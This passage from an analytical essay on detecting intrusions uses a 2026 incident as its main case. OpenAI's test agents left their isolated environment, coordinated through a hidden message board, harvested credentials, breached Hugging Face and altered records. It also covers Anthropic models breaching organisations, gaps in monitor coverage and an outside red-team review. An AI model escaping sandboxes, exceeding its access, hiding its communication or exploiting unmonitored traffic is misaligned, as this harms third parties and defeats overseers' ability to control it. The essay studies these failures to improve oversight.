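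Better detection can raise the published median, because an organisation that starts finding year-old intrusions adds long durations to the data. The overall median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Mandiant attributes this largely to espionage and to North Koreans working as remote IT staff, whose cases also had a median of 122 days. We can't tell from the median alone whether such intruders became more common or investigators became better at finding them.

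Outsiders tend to report intrusions late. Intrusions that organisations detected themselves had lasted about nine days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. An article on longform.social gives a median of 25 days for those that outsiders reported. Part of the gap is due to selection. If staff catch an intrusion on day 3, an outsider can't be the one to report it on day 25, so outsiders are left with the intrusions that were hardest to detect internally.

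A late report may also arrive after the evidence is gone. Intrusions involving one hidden program, BRICKSTORM, lasted an average of 393 days, while organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days. An organisation that learns of such an intrusion from an outsider can confirm that it happened, but may not be able to find out how the attackers got in or what else they took.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

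The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how internal alarms and outside reports can relate to each other. The agents were taking part in hacking tests and were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training runs left each other messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw an example of both |
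| 27 June | Agents' activity spread through OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made a shared server fail | Another alarm. Staff found that someone had taken control of the server, and shut it down |
| 7–8 July | The tests resumed, and agents reached the internet again | OpenAI mentions no alarm |
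| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI mentions no alarm |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alarm led staff to start shutting down the tests that day |
| 20 July | The two companies compared their evidence | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

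When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it didn't know that its own agents were the likely attackers. The alarm two days later concerned activity inside OpenAI that had played no part in the break-in, but while investigating it, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company.

OpenAI told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. It knew that someone had broken in, and OpenAI knew that its agents had been collecting credentials. The matching records showed that these were parts of the same incident.

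OpenAI deserves some of the credit, because its own alarm started the investigation that turned up the credentials. It might have contacted Hugging Face about them even if Hugging Face had never announced anything. Hugging Face also had the name of an OpenAI server, so it might have made the connection itself even if the agents had done nothing unusual on 19 July. Nobody had a record of the whole attack until 20 July.

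The account of the alarms comes mainly from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues independently examined the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, but OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit. They didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published and didn't try to confirm it.

### Missing alarms and misjudged alarms

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff read it and traced it to agents using a shared server as a message board, but advised that the run could continue. A monitor's silence was therefore only part of the problem. In a test of monitor sensitivity, this alert would count as a success, as would the one that nobody read at the US federal agency in 2024.

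The advice may have seemed reasonable. The agents were in a test of hacking ability, where activity that looks like hacking is normal, so a responder who knows an alarm came from such a test may assume it is harmless. Alarms from these tests are hard to interpret unless someone has decided beforehand which actions are out of bounds.

After the alarm of 5 July, staff shut the server down, removed the shared login that agents had been using, blocked the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Within about a day of the tests resuming, agents had found another way to the internet. OpenAI had treated the problem as a compromised server, but the agents still had the same impossible tasks and tendency to look for ways round them.

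By then, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't appreciate that the agents had a message board or why it mattered. The responders of 27 June had known about the board, but that knowledge hadn't reached these leaders. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI has monitors that look for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that departs from what the company expects of its models, such as deception or acting without permission. In October OpenAI acknowledged that these monitors weren't active in the tests where the break-in began. Its earlier monitoring had mostly covered agents writing code for employees. The five months without a top-level alarm that OpenAI reported for its coding monitor therefore gave no information about these tests.

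The two failures need different remedies, because a better monitor would have changed nothing on 27 June and a better procedure for handling alarms can't help when there is no alarm. OpenAI has extended monitoring to training runs and tests, and it now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. Whether that rule would have stopped the run on 27 June depends on what staff would have called a false alarm, since the activity was real but they knew which test it came from.

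### Replaying a known incident

OpenAI also argued that the safeguards on its public products would have caught the agents. It had switched these off for the tests to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI's claims about individual safeguards in its August report are not equally convincing.

The first safeguard blocks dangerous hacking requests before they reach a model. OpenAI says it would have flagged the models' answers in these tests as unsafe, which is plausible because the tests asked for hacking. It would then have prevented the incident by stopping the tests. But a safeguard that flags every answer in a hacking test raises an alarm whether or not the agent leaves the test and attacks a real company. Within the tests, s and f would both be close to 100%, so an alarm would be almost no evidence of a break-in.

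A second safeguard, called auto-review, has another model check risky actions before an agent carries them out. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run tested. This result is more relevant because auto-review judges individual actions. OpenAI did not report how many permitted actions it would also have flagged in those tests. That figure matters because a reviewer that flags most steps of an authorised hacking exercise would be hard to keep in use.

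The third claim concerns the newer monitors, which read an agent's recorded reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI wrote in August that these would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. By the time it returned to the claim in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, it had replayed the recorded activity through the expanded system. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

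The starting point of those two intervals is unclear. In OpenAI's August timeline, agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, over three days before the first breach on 11 July. The replay figures fit better with a later escape on the night of 9 July, when an agent took control of the machine hosting its test environment and then got online. If OpenAI counted from that escape, the alert would have come almost two days after agents first reached the internet, but still in time to stop the break-in.

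Replaying the incident through the new monitors is worth doing, because monitors that missed even a known attack would need more work. But catching this attack doesn't show how often they would miss one that nobody has seen. With one attack tested and caught, the exact formula behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 95% on the miss rate. Hundreds of agents took part, but they shared tools and instructions through the message board, so they don't count as hundreds of independent attacks.

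Even the 95% limit is generous, because it assumes the developers hadn't seen the attack used in the test. OpenAI says hindsight helped it get better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident. OpenAI also ran the replay itself, and nobody had published an independent check when it announced the result.

The replay also leaves out the people who respond to alerts. An alert 30 hours before the break-in helps only if someone stops the agents, and an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, had not led anyone to do so.

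An incident in September provides better evidence. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI says its monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Nobody had shown the monitors this incident beforehand. However, like any record of alarms, it shows that s is above zero but not how large it is.

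The new system includes random checks that could help show how much it misses. Its first layer is a set of classifiers that use little compute and look for warning patterns in a model's activations. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether these detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to a second layer, where another model reads the agent's reasoning and actions. If the second layer found 10 real problems in that sample, the first layer would have missed about 200, and about 190 of those would never have reached the second layer. The estimate would leave out any problems the second layer also missed.

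### Searching old records for unknown incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its past evaluations for break-ins. On 30 July it announced that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, some dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

This kind of search can reveal more about missed breaches than a replay, which tests whether a new monitor recognises a known incident. Anthropic searched records that had not raised sufficient alarm at the time, so the number of breaches it found is a minimum for how many had gone unrecognised.

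The true number could be higher, because a retrospective search, like any detector, can miss incidents. It covers only the records a company kept, and agents may have altered those records, as some did in the OpenAI tests. If AI models review the records, they may also accept the agents' explanations too readily. Hiding a few known incidents among the old records would show how often the search misses them.

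Anthropic had the records before July, but the search that found the breaches came after news of another company's incident. An outside discovery can therefore help organisations that had no part in it, because they learn what to look for. This works only if the first organisation publishes enough detail for others to recognise the same kind of incident in their own logs.

### An outside review of monitoring coverage

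For three weeks from 21 July, OpenAI also let two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, test the system that monitors its internal agents. According to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), the two researchers could read the company's code, the monitors' instructions and settings, and internal documents. They also interviewed about a dozen OpenAI researchers and engineers. Their two main aims were to estimate how much of the agents' activity the system monitored and to find out whether agents could disable or undermine it.

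The monitor's own log doesn't show how much of the activity it covers, because sessions that never reached it aren't in the log.

The researchers estimated that between 75% and 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic through the Responses API, an interface that lets programs send work to its models, was eligible for monitoring (Cross, 2026, *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*). This estimate covers only traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. For internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 99.2%. CNA carried a shorter version of the finding that applies the lower range to all internal agent traffic from models of that strength. That makes coverage look worse than the researchers found, although we can't calculate the overall figure without knowing how much traffic of each kind there was.

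The researchers said the true figure could lie some way outside this range in either direction. At 94%, the monitor would be unable to examine 60,000 of every million requests, rising to 250,000 at 75%. It could also miss misbehaviour in the requests it can examine. If it examined every eligible request and caught 80% of the misbehaviour in them, a hypothetical figure, it would catch between 60% and 75% of all misbehaviour.

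That calculation assumes misbehaviour is spread evenly across the traffic. If half of it happens in the 10% of traffic that is unmonitored, the monitors cover 90% of the traffic but only 50% of the misbehaviour. Something like this happened in July, when the agents' most serious misbehaviour took place in tests that the misalignment monitors didn't cover. An agent that knew which traffic was unmonitored could also deliberately misbehave there.

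The researchers found several weaknesses that agents could in principle have used to avoid the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't checked the fixes.

The review covered OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July and left out changes already under way. By late October, OpenAI said that it monitored every training run using reinforcement learning, every test and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, extends the claim to all internal deployments that use tools. If that is right, the 75–94% estimate is out of date. It is still the only one of these figures that came from outsiders with access to the code, and testing the new claim would take a similar review.

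Readers outside OpenAI also can't see most of what the researchers found. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what had been removed, although they could in some previous evaluations. OpenAI could also redact the August investigation of the agents' behaviour, but Wijk and colleagues were able to state that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they marked.

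If the August investigation doesn't mention a problem, readers have some assurance that OpenAI didn't remove it. But if the summary of the monitoring review doesn't mention one, the researchers may have looked and found nothing, may not have looked, or may have found something that the public version leaves out. Secrecy is reasonable because a published list of weaknesses would help anyone trying to exploit them. METR and Redwood described the review as a pilot and expect future ones to be more transparent.

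### The value of silence from outsiders

An outside report is strong evidence that something went wrong, particularly when its details match the company's own records, as the credentials did on 20 July. The lack of such reports is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. Outsiders report an attack only if it has an effect outside the company and someone notices the effect, works out which company is involved, and decides to tell the company.

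The July incident met every condition for discovery by an outsider. Hugging Face was able to detect the intrusion, the agents left behind the name of an OpenAI server, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion within three days of its end. If the agents had copied data from an organisation with poorer security, or if the victim had kept the matter private, OpenAI might have waited far longer for outside evidence. A subtler failure, such as an agent quietly leaving a mistake in OpenAI's own code, would have had no outside victim to notice it.

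Bayes' rule works for outsiders as it does for a filter, except that their sensitivity grows with time. Suppose outsiders would eventually report 40% of successful attacks on the company, half of those reports would arrive within 25 days, and false reports are rare. If the chance of an attack on a given day was 5%, the chance after different periods without a report is as follows:

| Time since the day in question | Share of attacks reported by then | Chance of an attack if nobody has reported one |
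|---|---|---|
| 1 day | almost none | 5% |
| 25 days | 20% | 4.0% |
| Several years | 40% | 3.1% |

The 40% is invented, and a company can't learn the real figure by counting the reports it receives, just as it can't learn its filter's sensitivity by counting alarms. The figure also varies by type of attack, since outsiders are likely to report ransomware and payments to the wrong account but much less likely to report a spy reading email. After several quiet years, the attacks still undiscovered will mostly be the kind that outsiders are less likely to report.

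The company can test part of this chain with planted attacks. It could create a fake but realistic customer file containing an email address used nowhere else, leave it where a thief would find it, and watch for messages to that address. It could also ask a partner to report a made-up intrusion and see whether the report reaches the security team. If the report sits unread in a general inbox, real reports could be missed the same way, so the security team's hearing of none is poor evidence that the company is safe.
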